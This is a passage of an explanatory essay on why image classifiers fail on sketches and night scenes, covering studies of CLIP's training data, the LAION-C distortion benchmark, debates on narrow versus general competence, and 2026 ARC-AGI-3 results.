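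To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. This text contained the class name in 94% of cases. They trained one ResNet-50 on these photographs with CLIP's method and another with ordinary class labels. When the two kinds of network had similar accuracy on ImageNet, they also had roughly similar accuracy on the other test sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's networks. The best version trained on the original captions classified 31.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 2.7% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch.

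Half a million captions may be too few to teach a network much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on its full collection. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The next experiment used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP more robust. A CLIP transformer trained on all of it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. For comparison, Fang and colleagues took a transformer that had learned from the same images, without any text, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of a picture. They then labeled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained the network on these as an ordinary classifier. This network, which had no text encoder, scored 35.7% and 18.8%, within about two points of CLIP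 on both measures.

The wording of the class descriptions made no difference to robustness either. In over a hundred variations, any gain in effective robustness came from lower ordinary accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Other methods with losses similar to CLIP's produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet alone. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers collect varied images without paying people to label them.

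Consistent with this conclusion, *Interpreting CLIP* reports that robust CLIP networks lose some, but not all, of their robustness after further training on ImageNet photographs.

Broader training data could help in two ways. CLIP may have learned features general enough for sketches by training on varied photographs, or it may have trained on many sketches.

### Taking the drawings out

A training set has domain contamination if it contains images from the domain a test treats as unseen, even if it contains no copies of the test images. An earlier study removed the images in LAION that closely resembled those in several test sets, and CLIP trained on the remaining images still did well on sketches. But deleting near-copies of one sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches of dogs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) found that at least 6.4%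 of the images left after that pruning were renditions.

To remove the whole domain, they started with about 200 million images, a version of LAION without near-duplicates, and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images were photographs or realistic computer graphics with fine texture. Renditions were sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. The ambiguous group held collages, pictures that were mostly text and other doubtful cases.

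Using these labels, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained classifiers to sort the other images by domain. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into a domain belonged there, as measured on a hand-labelled validation set. Thresholds this strict also reject many images that do belong, so most of the 200 million images went into neither LAION-Natural (57 million images) nor LAION-Rendition (16 million). At the same level of strictness, at least 7.9% of LAION is renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

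The test sets also needed cleaning. ImageNet-R, for example, is supposed to contain only renditions, but at least 5% of its images are natural ones. A network trained on photographs can classify these correctly without recognising any drawings.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then used CLIP's method to train vision transformers from scratch on sets of equal size, about 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

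| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| The same, with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The photograph-only network did as well on photographs as the others, so its low score on renditions was not due to general weakness. It scored 22.0% on renditions in the uncleaned tests, about four points higher than in the cleaned ones, because some of the uncleaned "renditions" were photographs.

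The swap may have changed the subjects of the images as well as their style, since people probably don't draw and photograph the same things equally often. But a large change of subject should also have affected accuracy on photographs, which hardly changed. The filtering was also imperfect. If 2% of LAION-Natural doesn't belong there, that is more than a million images, and some of them may be drawings, so a network trained on no drawings might score below 17.8%.

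These results narrow Fang's conclusion. LAION-Natural contains 57 million photographs, far more than ImageNet has. The network trained on them was about as robust on other photographs as one trained on unfiltered LAION data, but much less robust on sketches and other renditions. Training on varied photographs therefore seems to make a network robust to other photographs, while most of CLIP's advantage on drawings comes from training on drawings.

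More photographs alone did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. At every size, the photograph-only network was around 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on unfiltered images on most rendition tests. On natural images, its accuracy was about the same or better. They expect the same pattern with larger sets, but could not test one as large as OpenAI's collection.

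Photographs still helped the networks learn from drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to photograph sets of different sizes, networks with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This agrees with the earlier evidence that features learned from photographs are useful for drawings once a network has trained on some drawings. The best accuracy across both domains required a large share of each in the training set, and equal numbers of photographs and renditions were within the best range at every training set size they tried.

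The experiment did not cover night scenes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other domains to behave similarly, but note that some are harder to separate than photographs and drawings. Night is probably one of them, because dusk, floodlit streets and dim rooms lie between day and darkness. Until someone trains a network on web images without the dark ones, we can't tell how much of a web-trained network's accuracy at night depends on night photographs in its training data.

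### Sketches of a class never seen as a sketch

Removing every rendition is a severe test, because a network trained on web images will often have seen sketches, but none of a particular object. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats. They call this compositional generalisation, the ability to classify new combinations of a class and a style that the network has seen separately.

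Their main experiments used a ResNet-50 as the image encoder and Fang's captioned ImageNet photographs as the base training set. They added images from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes as photographs, sketches, paintings, clip art, infographics and quick doodles. They held back the sketches of some classes for testing. The training sets were similar in size, and the network had to choose among all of DomainNet's classes.

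| Training images | Accuracy on the held-back sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no DomainNet sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
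| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The rise from 19.5% to 36.9% closes 70% of the gap to the attainable 44.3%. Adding paintings, clip art and the other styles, without any sketches from DomainNet, accounts for 10.6 points of the rise. The images in these styles also included the tested classes. If dog was one of them, the network had trained on paintings and clip art of dogs, so it did not have to generalize directly from photographs to sketches.

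Training on sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy on the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show cats and chairs but never dogs, a network can learn that any sketch must show a cat, a chair or another sketched class. It will then misclassify a sketched dog even if it has useful features for dogs. To remove this shortcut, they instead used sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose by eight or nine points. The new sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch, so the change of dataset may have contributed to the gain.

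Training on all the other styles was not enough for a CLIP network to recognize quick doodles. It classified 50.7% of them correctly when it had also trained on doodles of the same classes, but only 1.7% when it hadn't. Accuracy without those doodles fell further, to 0.7%, when Kempf and colleagues removed the style names that appeared in some training captions and might have encouraged the network to treat doodles separately from other pictures.

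To look for the cause, the researchers identified the network units that most affected its output for each class and style. Doodles shared fewer of these units with other styles than the other styles shared with each other. The network seems to have learned a partly separate procedure for doodles that works only for classes it saw as doodles during training. Networks such as Sketch-a-Net, which classify crude sketches well after training on similar ones, may therefore also fail to recognise a new class drawn in the same way.

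Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. The classifiers improved as the number of styles increased, but CLIP was consistently more accurate on the unseen sketches. This qualifies Fang's finding that captions add nothing directly. Like other researchers, Kempf and colleagues suggest that the richness of captions may explain CLIP's lead.

### Unfamiliar images for web-trained networks

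If sketches are no longer unfamiliar to web-trained networks, testing for general competence requires something else. This was the purpose of LAION-C, the set of six artificial distortions that Li and colleagues designed. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet validation photographs from 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a photograph with a small picture of similar average colour.
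- Glitches shift strips of the image sideways and separate its colours.
- Vertical lines redraw the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes cover it with hundreds of circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers cover it with small patches from other photographs.
- The luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker.

The study tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. The "best model" column shows the highest score among the 18 models with detailed results, so its scores come from several models. ResNet-50 represents convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet.

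| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |

The best single model, a large transformer from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% across all six distortions. The best people averaged 55.2%, a figure that combines different individuals because each person saw only two of the distortions. ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. A network familiar only with blur and noise would be unlikely to do well on these images, so the gap between ResNet-50 and EVA is evidence of real progress.

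When Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer further on distorted photographs, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify many of the objects that the model had misclassified.

However, the models did not seem to classify the images in the way people do. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images with how often this would happen by chance:

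κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their errors are independent. If a model is right on 60% of images and a person on 50%, pₑ is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they have the same outcome on 65% of images, κ is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. All the models scored below 0.5 against people.

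That figure is harder to interpret because each image had only one human viewer, so the experiment couldn't measure how consistent people are with each other. There is other evidence of a difference, though. At the highest strength, stickers hid about 92% of the object on average, and some models could still name it. Li and colleagues think these models used the strips of background that remained visible. A model that identifies a boat from patches of water can beat a person on this test while relying on a shortcut that fails when the boat is on a trailer.

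The checkerboard result also may not fully apply to night scenes. Near-perfect accuracy shows that a model can handle large differences in brightness between neighbouring regions, like those under street lamps. But the checkerboard has no sensor noise, glare or motion blur, and its lighter squares may leave parts of the object clearly visible.

### How sure one can be that a distortion is new

Nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of images by eye, so Li and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. They also showed that web-trained models do well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. However, this difficulty is weak evidence that LAION-C's images are unlike the training data, because an image can be hard for other reasons, such as having most of the object covered.

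Their third method was to measure the distance between sets of images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network converts every image into a list of features, and the distance depends on the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

For a single feature, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, it is 4 + 1 = 5. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so the LAION-C images are further from LAION on average.

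An average can't show that similar images are absent. If one in 400 LAION images were a photographic mosaic, the mosaics would barely affect the mean, but a collection of 400 million would contain a million of them. The exact distortions are almost certainly new, but collages, glitch art and photographs covered in logos probably occur on the web. The training method matters too. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help them with covered objects. Stickers and shapes may therefore be less unfamiliar to EVA than they seem.

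Still, some of the progress on LAION-C should carry over to other unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.66 between LAION-C and ImageNet-C among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, which suggests that the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. Success on ImageNet-C should not predict success on LAION-C's very different distortions so well if it came only from training on distortions similar to ImageNet-C's. Differences in the models' general accuracy could explain part of this agreement.

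### Whether convolution is to blame

The best models on LAION-C were transformers, and most of the failures in the earlier literature involved convolutional networks, so the convolutional design is a plausible cause. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, for instance 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and every layer can combine information from any of them. A convolutional network has to build up a large receptive field layer by layer, which might make it harder to relate the parts of a drawing.

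Yet the network that scored 17.8% on renditions after training only on photographs was a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image from its first layer. In Kempf's experiments, replacing ResNet-50 with either of two transformers gave consistent results. Fang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the architecture and size of CLIP networks did not affect their robustness. For sketches, then, the training images matter much more than the choice between convolution and a transformer.

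LAION-C also allows a rough comparison. The four networks below were trained on LAION with CLIP's method and then on labelled ImageNet images. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design, and ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XXL (convolutional) | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| ViT-H (transformer) | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 87.6% | 42.3% |
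| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 85.4% | 36.4% |

The transformer is slightly ahead in the larger pair and the convolutional network in the smaller one. The pairs are only loosely matched because the networks differ in size, input resolution and the labelled images they trained on last. But the differences within each pair are much smaller than the 35-point gap between ConvNeXt-XXL and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which are both convolutional.

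Convolutional networks and transformers may have different strengths. ConvNeXt-XXL, a convolutional network, did better than the transformer ViT-H on mosaics, lines and glitches, but worse on the checkerboard and on covered objects. Li and colleagues suggest that processing an image in patches helps transformers adapt to light and dark regions separately. If so, the choice of design could matter more for uneven lighting than for sketches, but establishing this would require training both designs on the same images.

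### Multimodal models

Many people now use image recognition through multimodal models, which accept pictures and text and answer in words. Li and colleagues tested two, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 of the distorted pictures. The instructions listed the 16 categories with examples and told the models to guess when unsure. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the human average of 47.0% and below EVA. Both models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so these scores don't show how well current models recognise distorted images, let alone sketches or night scenes.

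To interpret a newer model's score on sketches, researchers would also need to know how many sketches it had trained on. This was already a problem with CLIP. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, so Fang, Mayilvahanan and their colleagues had to run their experiments on public collections.

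## What the failures show about narrow and general competence

A network that recognizes dogs in daylight photographs but not in sketches or at night is narrow in some sense. "Narrow" has at least three meanings, and evidence that a system is narrow in one sense may have no bearing on whether it is narrow in the others.

### Few tasks, few conditions, few cues

A system can be narrow because it performs few tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

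A system can also be narrow because it performs its task only on certain kinds of input. Chollet describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

A system may also depend on few cues, like a network that identifies dogs mainly by their fur. Such a system often works only in a narrow range of input conditions, but not always. In the American insurers' braking tests, the one car that had only radar did equally well by day and in the dark. A system can also be fairly broad in its tasks but narrow in its conditions, as a program would be if it could name, count and outline objects, but only in daylight photographs.

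In all the experiments on sketches and night scenes, the task is to name an object from a fixed list. The failures are therefore direct evidence that the networks are competent only in a narrow range of input conditions. They are only indirect evidence about which cues the networks use, so researchers had to shuffle, smooth and repaint photographs to find out. They have no bearing on the number of tasks a system can perform, which is what people usually mean by "narrow AI", because a network that recognised every sketch would still only name objects.

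### From a failed sketch to a general conclusion

One can still try to draw a wider lesson from the failures. The argument has four steps:

1. People who recognise an object in photographs also recognise it in sketches and at night, without further training.
2. A network that matches them on photographs does not.
3. So the network hasn't acquired the ability that its score on photographs was supposed to measure.
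4. So a high score on one distribution is weak evidence of general competence.

The argument applies only if someone took the score to measure more than the ability to sort photographs. Chollet considers task-specific performance a perfectly good measure when people want the system to do only the exact task specified. For example, a company that uses a classifier to sort studio photographs of its own products doesn't need it to recognize pencil drawings.

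### Are people the right standard?

Adults recognise drawings almost as well as photographs, but they have also seen picture books, road signs and thousands of evenings. Their advantage over the network may therefore come from experience rather than from a better way of generalising. One child who grew up with almost no pictures could still name line drawings, which is some evidence against this explanation, but he is a single case. Nobody could run the same experiment for darkness, because every child grows up seeing dusk.

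A fairer test would give people images that are unfamiliar to them, and they do badly on some of these. Almost every face we see is upright. Turning a picture upside down is a simple change that removes no information, but Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, found that it impaired people's memory for faces more than their memory for other things we normally see upright, such as houses. People also did worse than the best networks on most of LAION-C's artificial distortions.

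Chollet gives an example from outside vision. People shown a few points on a map can find a nearly optimal short route through all of them. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point. He concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, because it suits the kinds of problem that people meet.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for ignoring such limits and scoring other systems against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

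Given these limits, the first step shows only that recognition across photographs, sketches and dim light is possible, and that people who talk about "recognising dogs" normally mean an ability with that range. It doesn't show that people generalise to every image, or that they would do so from photographs alone. The rest of the argument depends only on these weaker claims.

### When a failure reflects the test

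A network's failure to recognise sketches also may not mean that it lacks the ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when someone tests it. In psychologists' experiments, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at a supported one, so they evidently know something about falling objects. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands.

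Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract was probably not the main obstacle.

Firestone derives three rules for comparing people with machines: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to each. Each rule has changed how researchers interpret at least one machine failure, and each suggests a reason why the failures on sketches and night scenes might not count against the classifiers.

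A classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say "some lines on a page". Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects. When the people also had to choose from a list of labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Having to choose from a list could also explain why a network gives any confident answer to an outline drawing. But it doesn't explain why the network ranks "envelope" above the correct label, which was also on the list. Firestone notes that benchmarks often give credit when the correct label is among a machine's top few choices. Even by that standard, VGG-19 failed on nearly all of Baker's outlines.

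Part of the failure on night scenes arguably lies in the input rather than in recognition. Human pupils widen in the dark and the retina adapts, so the brain doesn't receive a uniformly dimmed copy of the daytime signal. A standard network receives the low pixel values as they are. The edge layer that Lengyel and colleagues built, which divides out the intensity of the light, is a rough substitute for this adaptation, and it recovered about a third of the accuracy lost at night. The remaining gap is too large to attribute to the lack of adaptation without further evidence.

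Firestone also applies his distinction to texture. Networks trained on repainted photographs learn to classify by shape, so he argues that ordinary networks could have done so too if their training had required it. This is true of the architecture, but training on repainted photographs changed the network's weights. The experiment therefore shows that a convolutional network can learn to rely on shape, not that the photograph-trained one could already do so.

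The experiments that retrained only a network's last layers are better evidence that it already had many of the features needed to recognize detailed drawings. Whether its failure to use them is a lack of competence depends partly on how competence is defined. But the network learned the weights that combine these features, so they are hardly an external obstacle like a baby's clumsy hands.

 

The third step of the argument therefore holds for the network as a whole, since it cannot reliably name drawn objects. But the network did learn something about shape.

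In one of Firestone's cases, no excuse seemed to account for the networks' failure. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on simple line figures. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks had the same labels, and the figures were too simple for differences in eyesight to matter.

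Even this result was less final than it looked. Firestone mentions in a footnote that Funke, Borowski and colleagues had found a solution, though an inefficient one. Their paper, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), argues that such tasks may not require feedback connections, which standard convolutional networks lack. A failure on a fair test is good evidence about the networks tested, but much weaker evidence about what every network of that design could learn.

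### How much a high score is worth

A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that 10% of candidate networks are general, meaning that they recognise objects across styles and lighting, and that the rest are narrow. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much we would learn from each of three results.

| Result | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Chance that the network is general, given the result |
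|---|---|---|---|
| High score on new photographs | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| High score on sketches, with no sketches in training | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| High score on sketches, with many sketches in training | 80% | 75% | 10.6% |

A high score on photographs is weak evidence of general competence, because narrow networks also score well on them. Sketches provide strong evidence only if the training data contained none, which is why domain contamination matters so much for networks trained on the web.

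Among networks with similar training, however, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on many shifted test sets very well. Taori, Miller and their colleagues found that the two accuracies fall along straight lines when plotted against each other. Someone choosing between two ImageNet networks for use on slightly different photographs should therefore take the one with the better test score, but that score doesn't show that either network can recognize as wide a range of images as a person can.

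In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that no data set can measure general ability, however large it is, because every data set is a particular collection that particular people made for some purpose. ImageNet, which includes 120 breeds of dog, fits this description. The researchers compare benchmarks such as ImageNet to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms hold a rather arbitrary assortment, and the door marked "everything else" leads outside.

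A pollster can describe a whole country after questioning a thousand people because there is a population to sample from. But nobody has a list of all visual tasks and conditions from which to draw a fair sample, and ImageNet's organisers didn't claim to have one. Many different tests can still support a claim about a stated range of conditions, which is a more modest aim than measuring general ability.

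### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet thinks that adding more tests of skill would not solve the problem, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in their own knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or by supplying more training data. He illustrates the second method with an imagined table that stores every training example and gives each new input the label of the nearest stored one. With enough examples, the table could reach a high level of skill at almost any task without getting any better at generalising. It would recognise sketches and night scenes if it stored enough of both.

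Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation, which he also calls robustness, is the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution after training on a dense sample of it. His example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs in new pictures. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, he placed deep networks at the local level.

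He also asks whether a situation is new only to the system or also to its developers. Lengyel's edge layer was trained without night images, so its improvement at night counts as generalisation by the system. But its designers knew about night scenes and chose the layer to handle changes in light, so they did some of the generalising.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, he takes the average over a range of tasks of

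θ · G / (P + E),

where θ is the level of skill reached, G is how far the task requires the system to go beyond its experience, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it needed. Suppose two networks both learn to classify doodles with θ at 0.8, G at 0.5 and P at 1. If the first needs 1 unit of experience and the second needs 9, they score 0.20 and 0.04. Their test accuracy is identical, but the first network is five times as efficient.

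The full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly for a real network. In practice, one can count how many labelled sketches a network needs to reach a given accuracy. We would learn more about generality from that number than from the network's final score, provided we also knew what the network had trained on before.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

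Chollet's ideas led to a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of small games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The benchmark matters here because it is the most prominent attempt to measure general competence by how efficiently a system learns, although its games are very different from naming a sketched dog and the systems that play them are mostly language models.

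In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These scores are probably from the more favourable conditions, since the table's score for GPT-6 is close to the higher of that model's two results.

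The two results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate Firestone's distinction. Under the standard conditions, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. Under the other conditions, the software also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Much of the failure of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the test conditions. It scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

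Chollet replied that he rejects software containing knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings available to every user. Under the same rule, automatic exposure would be a fair aid for a network at night because any camera can use it, but a component built to recognise a particular set of test photographs would not.

GPT-6 Astra finished the games, and under the favourable conditions it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines, but by the benchmark's own measure it no longer does.

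But that measure is narrower than Chollet's formula. It counts actions within a game, but not the reasoning between them or the experience and knowledge a player brings to the first move. A model trained on thousands of similar games could learn a new one in very few actions. Its E would look small only because most of its experience came earlier.

The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train a model on the successful reasoning until nearly every test puzzle is close to a training example. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one puzzle. The model used the benchmark's code for translating numbers into colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

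For the third version, the designers checked that new games differed from earlier ones. They rejected a pair of games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule excludes near-copies but allows a good deal of overlap. If each solution takes 1,000 lines, the designers would reject the pair only if the joint program had 1,000 lines or fewer, meaning the second game added no length. Two games that shared 80% of their code would need about 1,200 lines and would pass.

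An independent test gives some reason to suspect that training on similar games played a part. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined its rules in an unusual way. Ning says training on games of the same genre would produce this pattern, but his test can't show what the training data contained. The later models have also far surpassed Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, and the test doesn't show how they succeeded.

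In the November table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.6% on the third. Test conditions may account for some of the drop, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a high score on a test designed to resist memorisation did not guarantee one on the next test in the series.

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's performance meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a related risk that a definition tied closely to one class of abstract puzzle ends up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The results do rule out the conclusion, which seemed reasonable in early 2026, that AI systems could not learn unfamiliar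 games as efficiently as people do.

### General or only well covered

Many defenders of large training sets would reply that training on more varied data produces broader ability, and the recent results give some support to this view. Networks trained on varied web images recognise far more kinds of picture than ImageNet networks do. People also owe part of their range to varied experience. If a system has trained on every condition it will meet, its users may not care whether it could handle others.

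The difference between narrow and general competence matters in practice when conditions combine. Suppose images vary in ten styles, five kinds of lighting, eight kinds of weather and ten viewpoints. That makes 33 conditions but 4,000 combinations. A system that has to see every combination needs examples of all 4,000, while one that can handle each condition independently may need examples of only the 33. No data set covers every possible combination, so in use the first system will eventually meet some it hasn't seen.

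Failures on combinations that the training data doesn't cover may matter even when they barely lower average accuracy. If a system is right 95% of the time on covered combinations and 20% of the time on the others, and the others make up 1% of its inputs, its overall accuracy is 94.25%, less than one point below 95%. That 1% might be pedestrians in reflective clothing on unlit roads.

An experiment can distinguish the two possibilities by excluding one domain from training while steadily adding others. If the training data merely covers more domains, the system's accuracy on the excluded domain should stay low until similar images enter the training set. If the system is becoming more general, its accuracy on that domain should rise as other domains are added, and it should need fewer and fewer labelled examples to learn it.

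The experiments on CLIP are partial versions of this, and their results are mixed. More photographs did not close the gap on renditions, as one would expect if performance depends on coverage, but they did reduce the number of drawings a network needed. Training on other styles helped a lot with sketches, which looks like a gain in generality, but hardly helped with quick doodles. So broader data does seem to make a network's ability somewhat broader, but how much depends on how closely the missing domain resembles those in training.

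### Is there one scale from narrow to general?

Better classifiers may not be a step towards general intelligence, even if more data makes them less narrow. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes as a fallacy the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called this the first-step fallacy, and whose brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus thought the overlooked obstacle was common sense.

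Chollet agrees in part. He writes that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general", and that chess programs succeeded through shortcuts that have nothing to do with human thought. But he also describes general intelligence as a spectrum that depends on the range of tasks and how efficiently a system learns them. The two views are compatible if the spectrum measures generalisation rather than skill, because a chess program could then improve for decades without moving along it.

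The disagreement depends partly on which of the three meanings of "narrow" is used. A continuum is plausible for input conditions, because networks can handle one more style or somewhat less light, and researchers can measure the gain. It is much less obvious for tasks, because adding sketches to a classifier's training set does not help it plan a journey or explain why the dog in the picture is wet.

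Developments since 2021 partly support each side. Single models now perform many different tasks, and they descend from programs that only predicted text, so the path from limited to broader systems was more continuous than Mitchell's comparison might suggest. Yet according to *ARC-AGI-3*, enlarging the models and their training data was not enough to solve the first ARC benchmark, and success came after developers added reasoning at the time of use. That looks more like a new technique than a continuation of the earlier approach. Mitchell's warning that success on one task doesn't by itself show how far away the others are remains sound.

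### Losing an ability and misdirecting it

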